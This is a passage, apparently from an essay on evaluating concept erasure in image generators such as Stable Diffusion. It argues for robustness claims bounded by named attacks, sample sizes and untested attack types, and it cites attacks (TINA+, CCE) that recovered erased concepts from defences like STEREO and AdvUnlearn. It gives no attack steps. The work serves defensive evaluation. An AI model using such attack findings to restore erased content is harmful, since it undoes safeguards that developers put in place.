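A claim with stated limits is longer and less impressive than "robust erasure", but developers can defend it and another team could check every part of it. For VisualErase, the claim might be that after Van Gogh's style was erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4, seven named attacks from three families, some with full access to the weights, produced no picture that a specified classifier labelled as Van Gogh. If each attack was tried on fifty cases, its true success rate on similar cases is probably below 6 per cent. The claim should also name the two attacks that guided the choice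 of settings and the kinds of attack the developers did not test.

A bounded claim is also less likely to become false when someone invents a new attack. TINA+ recovered concepts that STEREO had erased, so a claim that those concepts were gone would have been proved false. But the 2024 results still describe how STEREO responds to the attacks in its original tests.

A finite set of tests can more easily show that a defence fails than that it is safe. A general claim of robustness is false if one attack reliably succeeds using only the access the claim assumes, no matter how many other attacks fail. The CCE results are therefore enough for an operator to reject AdvUnlearn for an open release, even without knowing whether another defence will withstand every future attack.
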